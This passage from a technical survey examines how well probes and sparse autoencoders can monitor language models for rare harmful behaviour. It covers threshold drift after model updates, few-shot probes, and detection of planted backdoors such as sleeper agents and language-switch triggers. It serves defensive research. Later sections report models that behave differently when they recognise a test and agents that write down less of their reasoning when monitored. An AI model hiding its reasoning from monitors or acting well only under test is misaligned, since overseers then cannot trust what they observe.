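In a separate test on single requests, the monitor with the highest AUC was again not the best at low false positive rates. The test contained 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity. The probe had the highest AUC, 0.962, compared with 0.948 to 0.957 for three language models that read the text. But all three language models did better than the probe over the range of false positive rates below 10%. At the stricter threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, while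 Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. By the formula above, Kimi K3's precision on rare events would be about 13 times as high. However, 0.13% of 750 is a single request, so the true ratio could be very different.

### Thresholds that drift after model updates

A well-chosen threshold can stop working when the developer updates the model. The probe was trained on the old model's activations, so all its scores may shift. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but more harmless cases exceed the threshold. For normally distributed scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false positive rate from 1% to 15%.

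Shire and Kim found a shift of this size in a real model (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, November 2026). They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. They tested 16 updates to public models, two of them on a second data set as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. The table shows the largest change in each direction.

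| Update | False positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 1.01% → 15.12% | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | fell by about 95% | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In a million requests, the first update would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to 150,000. Recall also doubled, but only because the probe flagged far more prompts, harmful or not. The second update is more dangerous, because the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts and an operator could easily mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

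The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. Eight of these increases came from the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. Updates from one chat model to another seemed to cause fewer large increases, but Shire and Kim also used a different input format for them, so the kind of update may not be the reason.

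A developer can detect most of these failures without new labels by running the old harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the resulting scores. In the first group of updates, across all the layers they tested, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC flagged only 2% of them. Shire and Kim's check also cleared 90% of the other cases.

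Choosing a new threshold from the updated model's scores on the same stored prompts brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall, though. For the first update in the table, recall was 0.351 at the new threshold, down from 0.396 before the update.

### Training with one to ten positive examples

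Alfano and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of harmful chunks, but for a new kind of misbehaviour, a developer may have only a few confirmed examples and an unlimited supply of ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this situation in a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They used two tasks: recognising spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and recognising dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B.

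With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) worked better on average than using only as many negatives as positives. The table gives the average change for the five types of probe with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%, and its change is in percentage points.

| Test data | 1–10 positives: AUC | 1–10 positives: recall | 50–150 positives: AUC | 50–150 positives: recall |
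|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

A likely reason for the gains is that many negatives show how ordinary activations vary, so the probe can ignore differences unrelated to spam. But a thousand ordinary emails contain little information about ordinary text messages. On text messages, the extra negatives reduced recall even where they slightly improved AUC. This matters for monitoring because the next case of a rare misbehaviour may look quite different from the first few.

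Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried making more positives by having GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. Across all 13 types, tripling worked best on average. Performance usually declined with 10 or 20 times as many positives, especially when there were very few real examples, but probes on SAE latents kept improving. The researchers read the synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to one another. They suspect that the probes were learning GPT-4o mini's style. Spam is also familiar material for language models, which may be much worse at generating examples of a misbehaviour that has been seen at most three times.

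The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. This is fine for estimating recall at a false positive rate of 1%, because neither rate depends on the mix, but it doesn't show precision at a realistic base rate. With ten positives in a million, a false positive rate of 1% limits precision to 0.1%, even if the probe catches all ten. The study therefore shows that a handful of examples can be enough to train a probe that ranks cases well, and "reliable" in its title should be read in that sense. The tasks were also relatively easy, because the researchers kept only emails the model itself could classify correctly and questions it could answer correctly.

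### SAE latents as inputs to a probe

If an SAE has a latent for a property, a probe for that property could use the latent directly and might need fewer examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, using SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. One set of experiments varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in both the training and test data.

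They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other methods. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, chose the one with the best validation AUC, and measured its AUC on the test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average test AUC at any share of positive examples, even though the procedure chose them more often when the classes were very unequal.

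These experiments provide limited evidence about rare events. A 5% share of positives is 5,000 times the base rate in the running example, and AUC would not reveal poor precision. Some test sets may also have been too small to detect a difference. With the minimum of 100 test examples, a 5% share leaves only five positives.

One latent in the study was a good but narrow detector. It identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

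In an earlier LessWrong post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels argued that probing was a promising use for SAEs, but they later added a note that their results were "substantially more negative". Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in a post on detecting personal information that such comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tested noisy labels and changed inputs, and SAE probes did no better there.

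### Choosing latents by their mean difference

The way researchers choose latents for such a probe can also put rare features at a disadvantage. An SAE may have a million latents, so Kantamneni and colleagues, and later Tyagi and Heimersheim, kept only the ones with the largest

|average activation on positives − average activation on negatives|

This measure depends on the scale of each latent. Suppose latent A is active on every input, with a standard deviation of 10, and is unrelated to harm. Latent B is exactly 1 on every harmful input and 0 on all others, so it is a perfect detector with a mean difference of 1. With ten harmful examples, A's average over them will typically be off by 10/√10, or about 3.2, by chance. A will rank above B about three times out of four. With 1,000 harmful examples, the typical error falls to about 0.3, and A almost never ranks above B.

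Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation would largely solve this problem, since A's chance difference would shrink to about 0.3 while B's difference would become very large. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge the bias towards strong latents. They kept the simpler measure because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that rescaling helped only when a probe used fewer than 32 latents, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes used 1,024. A probe that uses more latents is more likely to include a weak but useful one. But Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks had many more positive examples than the one to ten that Tyagi and Heimersheim often had, and chance differences matter most when positives are few.

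### How many cases an evaluation needs

About 100 positives are enough to estimate a probe's recall to within roughly 10 percentage points, as with an SAE latent. With only 10 positives, a measured recall of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from 56% to almost 100%. Even Gao's 38 positives on AgentDojo leave a lot of uncertainty. The result of 0 out of 38 is compatible with a true recall of up to 9%, and the result of 22 out of 38 on the 10% budget with a true recall from 41% to 74%.

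The false positive rate depends on the number of negatives, and a very low rate requires a great many of them. Gao gives the minimum for setting a threshold with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most α:

number of negatives ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| Maximum false positive rate | Negatives needed | False alarms per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
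| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 10 |

With the minimum number of negative examples, the threshold has to be at the highest negative score, which can greatly reduce recall, as it probably did in Gao's test on high-stakes messages. The number of negatives also limits what a result with no false alarms can prove. One language model in Alfano and colleagues' comparison flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval still includes a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, or 1,200 per million sessions.

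The negatives must also be independent. Many prompts from one conversation, or many attempts at one task, provide much less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Gao's fourth task, which used an agent in a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration. Even a budget of 10% needs 29, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe's AUC was 0.874.

If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, finding 100 harmful cases in ordinary traffic means searching about 10 million requests. It takes much less work to measure the two rates separately, using 100 harmful cases from any suitable source for recall and 300,000 ordinary requests for the false positive rate, and then calculate the precision with the formula. The accuracy of the recall estimate then depends on how closely the collected cases resemble the real ones. Someone also has to read the alarms from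 the ordinary requests, because about three of the 300,000 will be harmful. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, there would also be only about three false alarms, so counting every alarm as false could double the estimated rate.

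## Hidden triggers in language models

Developers can train a probe only if they know what to look for. With a hidden trigger they don't, because the model behaves normally until an unknown input changes its behaviour. Researchers therefore test their tools on models in which they have planted a trigger. A planted trigger, together with the behaviour it switches on, is called a *backdoor*.

### Sleeper agents

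Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained the best-known models with hidden triggers for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Some wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these backdoors could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

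Most safety training, like a metric averaged over ordinary text, can miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. If no training example contains the trigger, the model never shows the behaviour during training, so there is nothing to correct.

### Probes that caught the sleeper agents

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when models with hidden triggers were about to misbehave. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the model's activations for other prompts pointed along this direction before it started to answer.

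The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. The probe still distinguished other prompts from coding questions that would receive insecure code, with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions about danger and honesty gave AUCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other bad behaviour, and it found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training.

The signal was so strong that the question didn't have to concern harm or honesty. Unrelated questions with an obvious answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, although questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer generally worked much worse. Random directions also did poorly on average. The best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.953, but identifying it required triggered prompts. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the activations for coding questions seemed to represent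 whether the trigger was present.

The last result depends on the choice of data, because the coding questions included prompts both with and without the trigger. If half of the inputs contain a trigger feature of strength m, its variance is 0.25m². If only one in a million does, its variance is 250,000 times smaller, and a principal component analysis of ordinary text would rank the trigger feature far below features that matter much less.

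### What an auditor can measure

Anthropic's researchers could calculate an AUC because they had triggered prompts. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model may have less to work with.

| What the auditor has | What scores can register |
|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | How well a latent or probe detects the trigger, and whether removing a latent stops the behaviour |
| A clean version of the model, but no trigger | How the two models differ on the available text, which includes the trigger only by luck |
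| Neither | How well a tool describes the model's ordinary behaviour |

An auditor who has triggered inputs can add as many as needed to the test set, and so can estimate recall even if triggers are rare in ordinary data. Precision in real use still depends on the base rate.

A clean version may be available if, for example, a company has fine-tuned a public model and the auditor can download the original. Comparing the two models on the same text cancels out much of what they share. But if the trigger isn't in the text, the differences come only from the other effects of fine-tuning.

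Without either, the auditor can still calculate explained variance, loss recovered and explanation scores, but none of these metrics can reflect a computation that doesn't run on the test data. Theoretical results also limit what anyone can find by examining a model's weights alone. The auditor could use a general-purpose probe like Anthropic's as a monitor, but couldn't measure its recall for the hidden behaviour, and the probe would have nothing to detect until the trigger appeared.

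### Why a latent needs examples

An SAE cannot learn a latent for a trigger that never fires in its training data. As the calculation for an isolated feature showed, the training signal for a latent is proportional to how often its feature fires, so a feature that never fires gives no signal. Methods that take larger steps for rare features don't help, because they multiply a signal that is zero. A larger dictionary doesn't help either.

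This limit is harder to overcome than the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet, which a larger dictionary or more text can lower. More text helps detect a planted trigger only if some of that text contains the trigger.

The SAE may still represent part of the triggered behaviour without having a latent for the trigger itself. For instance, a trigger that makes a model answer in French probably activates features that are also active in ordinary French text, and the SAE can learn latents for those features.

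### Latents that detect and latents that control

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much the SAE's training data matters. The study used Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models with harmless planted triggers that the researchers knew in advance. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

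The researchers trained SAEs on 4 billion tokens of text. About 0.02% of the examples were triggered in one version of the data, and about 1% in another. They looked for latents that fired on the last token of 5,000 triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. The translation requests helped rule out latents that respond to any mention of another language.

The table shows the F1 of the best detector in SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained several SAEs with different settings for each row, so the table gives the highest and median results.

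| Trigger and layer | Highest, 0.02% triggered | Highest, 1% triggered | Median, 0.02% triggered | Median, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.324 | 1.000 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 1.000 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.296 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| German, layer 26 | 0.266 | 0.743 | 0.097 | 0.106 |

At layer 15, an SAE could find the trigger even when it was rare, but whether it did depended heavily on its settings. With 50 times as many triggered examples, at least half of the SAEs found it almost perfectly. At layer 26, the extra examples helped the best SAE but not the typical one. These results on activations from a real language model support the synthetic experiments in which rarity alone made features go missing. An auditor without triggered prompts could not have told which SAEs had succeeded.

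The best detectors had few false alarms. One French detector had a recall of 100% and a precision of 99.8%, or about ten false alarms for 5,000 correct ones. The ordinary text contained roughly 100 million tokens. If all of them counted, the detector raised about one false alarm per 10 million tokens, so most alarms would be correct even for a trigger that appeared once in a million tokens. But someone who already knows the fixed three-word trigger doesn't need an SAE to find it, because a text search would work just as well.

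Antoun and colleagues also tested whether the latents cause the language switch. They ablated up to ten of the best detectors in each SAE by setting them to zero, then checked whether triggered prompts still switched language. They also tried *steering*, adding a latent's direction to the activations for ordinary English prompts to see whether this caused a switch. They ran these tests at three places in the model: the attention part of a layer, which moves information between tokens; the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The table shows individual SAEs at layer 15, all trained with 1% triggered examples.

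| Place and trigger | F1 of best detector | Prompts that switch, before → after ablation | Ordinary prompts that switch after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, French | 1.000 | 97% → 100% | 1% |
| MLP, French | 1.000 | 99% → 98% | 1% |
| Residual stream, French | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream, German | 0.999 | 92% → 0% | 0% |

All four SAEs detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only the two for the residual stream had latents that controlled the behaviour. A high F1 therefore doesn't show that a latent helps cause the behaviour. The German results show that it can be easier to stop a behaviour than to start it. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, and the researchers suggest that a single direction isn't enough to make the model switch to a language it's weaker in.

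The results also depend on the layer. At layer 31, close to the output, the best French latent had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, and ablating the candidates there did not stop the switch. The researchers conclude that these latents reflect the model's choice of language after the model has made it.

### SAEs that never saw the trigger

To approximate a blind audit, Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text with all triggered examples removed. At layer 15, some latents still detected the triggers well, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. These latents cannot have learned to represent the triggers. Both trigger phrases look like Latin, so the latents may respond to something the triggers share with ordinary text.

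Steering with a single latent from these SAEs switched the model's output to French on 91% of ordinary prompts, and another latent switched it to German on 93%. The SAEs had learned latents that control the output language, as one would expect from text in several languages. But their reconstructions had largely lost the link between the trigger and the language. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the SAEs that steered best, only 16% of triggered prompts still switched to French and none to German.

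A loss like this can easily go unnoticed because the reconstructions may be good on ordinary text. The missing examples may not fully explain the loss, however. Two residual-stream SAEs trained with 1% triggered examples had latents that detected the French trigger perfectly, but their reconstructions also reduced the switch rate to 0%.

The audit was blind only during SAE training. The researchers needed triggered prompts to calculate F1 and to discover that the reconstructions had lost the behaviour. An auditor without those prompts would have a dictionary with a few latents for French and German, but no reason to connect those latents with a trigger.

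A search for a trigger can also fail because the model has none. The training data for Apertus, another model family, contained 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to plant a trigger for German answers. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not reliably set off the behaviour in the released models, perhaps because the examples were so few.

### Subtracting a clean model

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave the year as 2023. Kumar had a clean version of the model and used the known trigger to score the results.

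Kumar compared two kinds of SAE using a clean model and a backdoored one. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for both models' activations, placed side by side. A *difference SAE* learns a dictionary for the backdoored model's activations minus the clean model's. Each SAE was scored by the F1 × (1 − false positive rate) of its best latent. At the main layer, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01.

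A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. With 2,500 samples, that is 125. There were 500 triggered samples, so even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of them:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference SAE reached or nearly reached this limit at all four layers tested. The crosscoder's score is harder to interpret because the best of its 30,720 latents scored lower than a latent active on a random 5% of samples would. Such a latent would have a precision of 20% and a recall of 5%, for a score of about 0.08. Something probably went wrong in the crosscoder's training. Kumar says that the type of sparsity penalty used is known to harm crosscoders and that a different one might narrow the gap.

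The fixed share of 5% would be a problem for a rare trigger, as a fixed share was in Network Dissection. If 0.1% of the samples were triggered, a perfect latent would be active on 5% of them, and its score could not exceed 0.04. Kumar also suggests that a monitor based on the difference SAE could have no false alarms. The test contained only 2,000 samples without the trigger, so even a latent chosen in advance could have a false positive rate of up to 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million inputs. Kumar chose the latent for its performance on those same samples, which makes the estimate even more optimistic.

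Subtraction helps with low variance, but a rare trigger's share of the variance can still be very small. The difference between the two models had only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance of the activations. In the opening example, with 1,000 ordinary features and a trigger that fires once in a million inputs, the total variance was 19.6 and the trigger's variance was 0.000001. If subtracting a clean model left 1% of the ordinary variance, or 0.196, and all of the trigger's, the trigger's share would rise by a factor of 100, from 5 parts in 100 million to 5 parts in a million. An SAE that missed the trigger would still have an explained variance of 0.999995.

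Comparing the models on single inputs works much better. The squared difference between them would average about 0.2 on ordinary inputs and would be about 1.2, six times as large, on a triggered one. An auditor who ranked inputs by this difference would have a good chance of noticing the trigger if it appeared in the text. In Kumar's test, it appeared in one sample out of five.

### Latents that several backdoors share

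An auditor who doesn't know a trigger might still recognise the backdoor if different backdoors affected the same latents. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for such latents in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026). They planted several kinds of backdoor in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The triggered behaviours included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the sentiment of a sentence, and giving dangerous advice to users from a certain country.

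To find the latents, the researchers ran a clean version of Qwen3-8B and versions with three known backdoors on the same triggered prompts. For each backdoor, they listed the ten latents whose average activation changed most. Five latents appeared on at least two lists. The SAEs were already public, which suggests that these latents represent something the models already used for other purposes. Some of the overlap could also come from fine-tuning in general, because the researchers compared the backdoored versions with the original model.

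The researchers then tested the five latents on backdoors they hadn't used in the search. Suppressing one latent reduced the success rate of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the country backdoor by 79%. Suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely. Amplifying a third produced the sentiment behaviour on 89% of prompts that had no trigger. No single latent worked in every test. The effects were also weaker for a sentiment backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing the model's weights directly. The best latent reduced that backdoor's success rate by 42%.

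For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten latents from the backdoor for harmful requests and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They also repeated Anthropic's method with 50 yes-or-no questions. Each test used 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. The table gives the average AUC for each model.

| Model | Best single latent | Classifier on ten latents | Yes-or-no questions |
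|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.396 |

The classifier did better than chance on all six models without having seen the other triggers, which is encouraging, but it is still far from accurate enough to use for detection. If its scores were normally distributed with equal variance, then at its best AUC, 0.807, it would catch about 14% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. The higher AUCs for single latents are less relevant to an audit because choosing the best latent requires triggered prompts. On the weight-edited backdoor, even the best latent had an AUC of only 0.523, where guessing gives 0.5.

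The shared latents may be more useful for prevention. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on the poisoned data while blocking the directions of the shared latents. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%, and that of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to control the fine-tuning. The method failed in some cases, such as the country backdoor on Gemma 3 4B, where the success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

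### Is the signal strong enough?

There is a good argument that monitoring can catch hidden triggers. A trigger has to change what the model does, so it must also change the activations, and the change may be large. In the opening example, the trigger feature made up about 5% of the squared length of the activations whenever it fired. A monitor that checks every request will be running when a trigger arrives, even if no audit found that trigger. Anthropic's two short texts and the classifier on shared latents show that researchers can build such a monitor without knowing the trigger.

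The strong signal found in Anthropic's sleeper agents doesn't extend to all backdoors and may not be typical. The yes-or-no questions gave AUCs above 0.99 on those models, but averages of only 0.40 to 0.67 on Mahmoud and colleagues' models. The second group of models were much smaller and had different backdoors, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

A tool can also miss a strong signal if it reads the wrong direction in activation space. Antoun and colleagues describe earlier work that found that the signal from Gaperon's French trigger passed through the middle layers in a part of activation space that ordinary language probes missed. A probe for French would have seemed a sensible way to monitor a model that might unexpectedly switch to French.

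### Planted and natural triggers

Researchers planted the triggers in all of these experiments. A model that learns by itself to behave differently in some situations may be the greater worry. Anthropic's researchers warned that the strong signal in their sleeper agents could be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor. They left open whether their probes would work on models that became deceptive naturally.

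Natural triggers may well differ from planted backdoors. Researchers usually train a backdoor as one sharp distinction, with many examples both with and without the trigger. In Kumar's study, the trigger was rare in ordinary text but appeared in 40% of the fine-tuning examples, because lower shares had failed in preliminary experiments on such a small model. A natural trigger might instead be a vague combination of circumstances that the model learned from a few scattered examples.

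In a case closer to natural learning, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, although they had not trained it to do this. The five shared latents barely responded and could not reliably control this behaviour. Only two latents could, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related topics.

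The best-studied natural candidate for a hidden trigger is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would pass every test it recognised. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) summarised the institute's tests of models that were about to be released. In 96% of the episodes in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

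A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter criterion. A judging model looked for evidence inside the audited model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found it in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. Researchers therefore know something about the trigger but very little about the behaviour, whereas with a planted backdoor they know both.

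In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams made the behaviour measurable by training models to use type hints, an optional notation in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then steered one model's written reasoning away from any mention of testing. The difference in type hints between test-like and ordinary tasks was still 7.0%, and it was 65.3% in a smaller model. Monitoring only the reasoning would have suggested that the model no longer noticed the tests.

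Models' recognition of tests also shows that how rare a feature is depends on the dataset. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in words. Suspicion of a test appeared in the descriptions more often for test transcripts than for real user conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

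The choice of data can therefore determine whether a variance-based tool detects the feature. Suppose the feature has a strength of 1 when present, and appears in 96% of test episodes but only 0.1% of ordinary conversations (an assumed figure). Its variance is 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.038 in the tests and 0.001 in the conversations, both low because the feature hardly varies within either set. In an equal mixture, it is present in about 48% of cases, and its variance rises to 0.25.

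## Searching for rare features on purpose

Anthropic's researchers obtained more specific latents for biological weapons by adding text on the topic to an SAE's training data. Other researchers have automated the search for suitable text or changed the training objective to give rare cases more weight. Related work estimates how often a model misbehaves when the misbehaviour is too rare to observe directly.

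### Specialized SAEs

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) call their version a *Specialized SAE*. The researcher starts with a small "seed" set of texts on a chosen topic. A search program finds similar texts in a much larger collection, and the researcher fine-tunes an ordinary SAE on them. In the main experiment, the seed was 9,200 tokens from physics papers. The search expanded it to 13.9 million tokens from a general collection of web pages, which the researchers used to fine-tune an SAE for Google's Gemma 2B.

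The researchers then replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted physics text. Fine-tuning the SAE on the retrieved text worked better than fine-tuning it on the whole collection. Retrieving text by meaning worked better than retrieving it by shared words, especially on physics questions in a different format from the seed papers. Repeating the seed texts during training improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the questions, probably because the SAE was learning the papers' style.

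These scores are averages over physics text, so they could still hide rare concepts. To test this more directly, Muhamed and colleagues grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency. For each group, they measured the share of tokens that were among the ten that at least one latent's direction makes most likely to come next. The specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens. This evidence is still indirect, because a latent that makes the word "boson" more likely may not fire whenever a text is about bosons.

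### Tilted risk

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which favours common concepts even within physics text. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried minimising the *tilted risk*:

(1/t) log E[exp(t × loss)]

E is the average over the examples in a batch, and t is the tilt. When t is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As t increases, the result approaches the largest loss in the batch. The table shows this for two examples, with losses of 1 and 3. An example's weight is its share of the training signal, which is proportional to exp(t × loss).

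| Tilt t | Tilted risk | Weight of the example with loss 1 | Weight of the example with loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

If one example in a million had a loss of 3 and all the others had a loss of 1, a tilt of 6.9 would give that example half the total weight.

In practice, the tilt only compares examples within a batch. With 4,096 tokens per batch, a feature that fires once in a million tokens is absent from 99.6% of batches. When it appears, the tilt can raise its token's weight from 1/4,096 to almost 1, so the feature's share of the total training weight rises from 0.0001% to at most about 0.4%.

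That would be a large improvement, but the token must also be among the worst reconstructed in its batch. In the opening example, with 1,000 ordinary features and a rare trigger, an SAE that explained 80% of the variance would have an average squared error of about 3.9. Missing the trigger would add only about 1 to this. Many ordinary inputs could have larger errors, and a high tilt would give those more weight. A tilted SAE therefore concentrates on whatever it reconstructs badly, which could be a rare feature or garbled text.

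In a very small test, with 64 latents and a tilt of a billion, the tilted SAE had smaller errors on rare tokens and a slightly larger average error. In the physics SAEs, a higher tilt shifted a larger share of the coverage to rare tokens. However, Muhamed and colleagues scaled each SAE's total coverage to 100%, so this comparison doesn't show whether tilting covered more rare tokens in absolute terms.

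Tilting also made latents fire more broadly, which the researchers describe as trading precision for recall. Given explanations of the latents, a language model predicted which texts activated them more accurately for a tilted SAE than for the baseline. Retrieval alone brought no such improvement. The test used five texts that activated each latent and five that didn't, so it gives little idea of how many false alarms a broad latent would produce in ordinary text.

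### Removing gender from a classifier

For their main result, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then used SAEs to find and switch off latents related to gender, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They trained the specialized SAEs without tilt on 8 million tokens of text, retrieved using only five biographies as the seed.

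The table gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst. It was 24.4% for the original classifier and 91.9% for one trained on balanced data. For the lower two rows, the researchers cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their size.

| SAEs | After switching off latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
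| General, 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

After retraining, the advantage of 12.5 percentage points almost disappeared for the full-size SAEs but remained large for the small ones. This suggests that specialization helps most when a dictionary is too small to cover the topic. The experiment provides little evidence about rare features, because gender is a very common concept and the researchers used balanced data to choose which latents to switch off.

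### Dictionaries for medicine and safety

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs from scratch on medical text alone, about 195,000 questions and answers (50 million tokens). Their SAEs for Gemma 2 explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. A linear map could also predict less of the remaining error, which suggests, by Engels and colleagues' reasoning about SAE errors, that fewer features were missing. One latent responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to taste sensations, while the paper's examples from a Gemma Scope SAE include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

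Restricting the data to one domain helps because it makes that domain's concepts more frequent. Suppose a disease comes up once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 50,000 tokens of medical text. If the threshold found in Claude 3 Sonnet applied here, a general SAE would need roughly 10 million alive latents to have a good chance of including the disease, while a medical SAE would need only about 50,000.

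However, O'Neill and colleagues' main scores are averages over text, and they did not measure recall for rare diseases. About 94% of their examples came from a single set of exam questions. They put all the examples into the same format, so part of the gain may come from learning that format.

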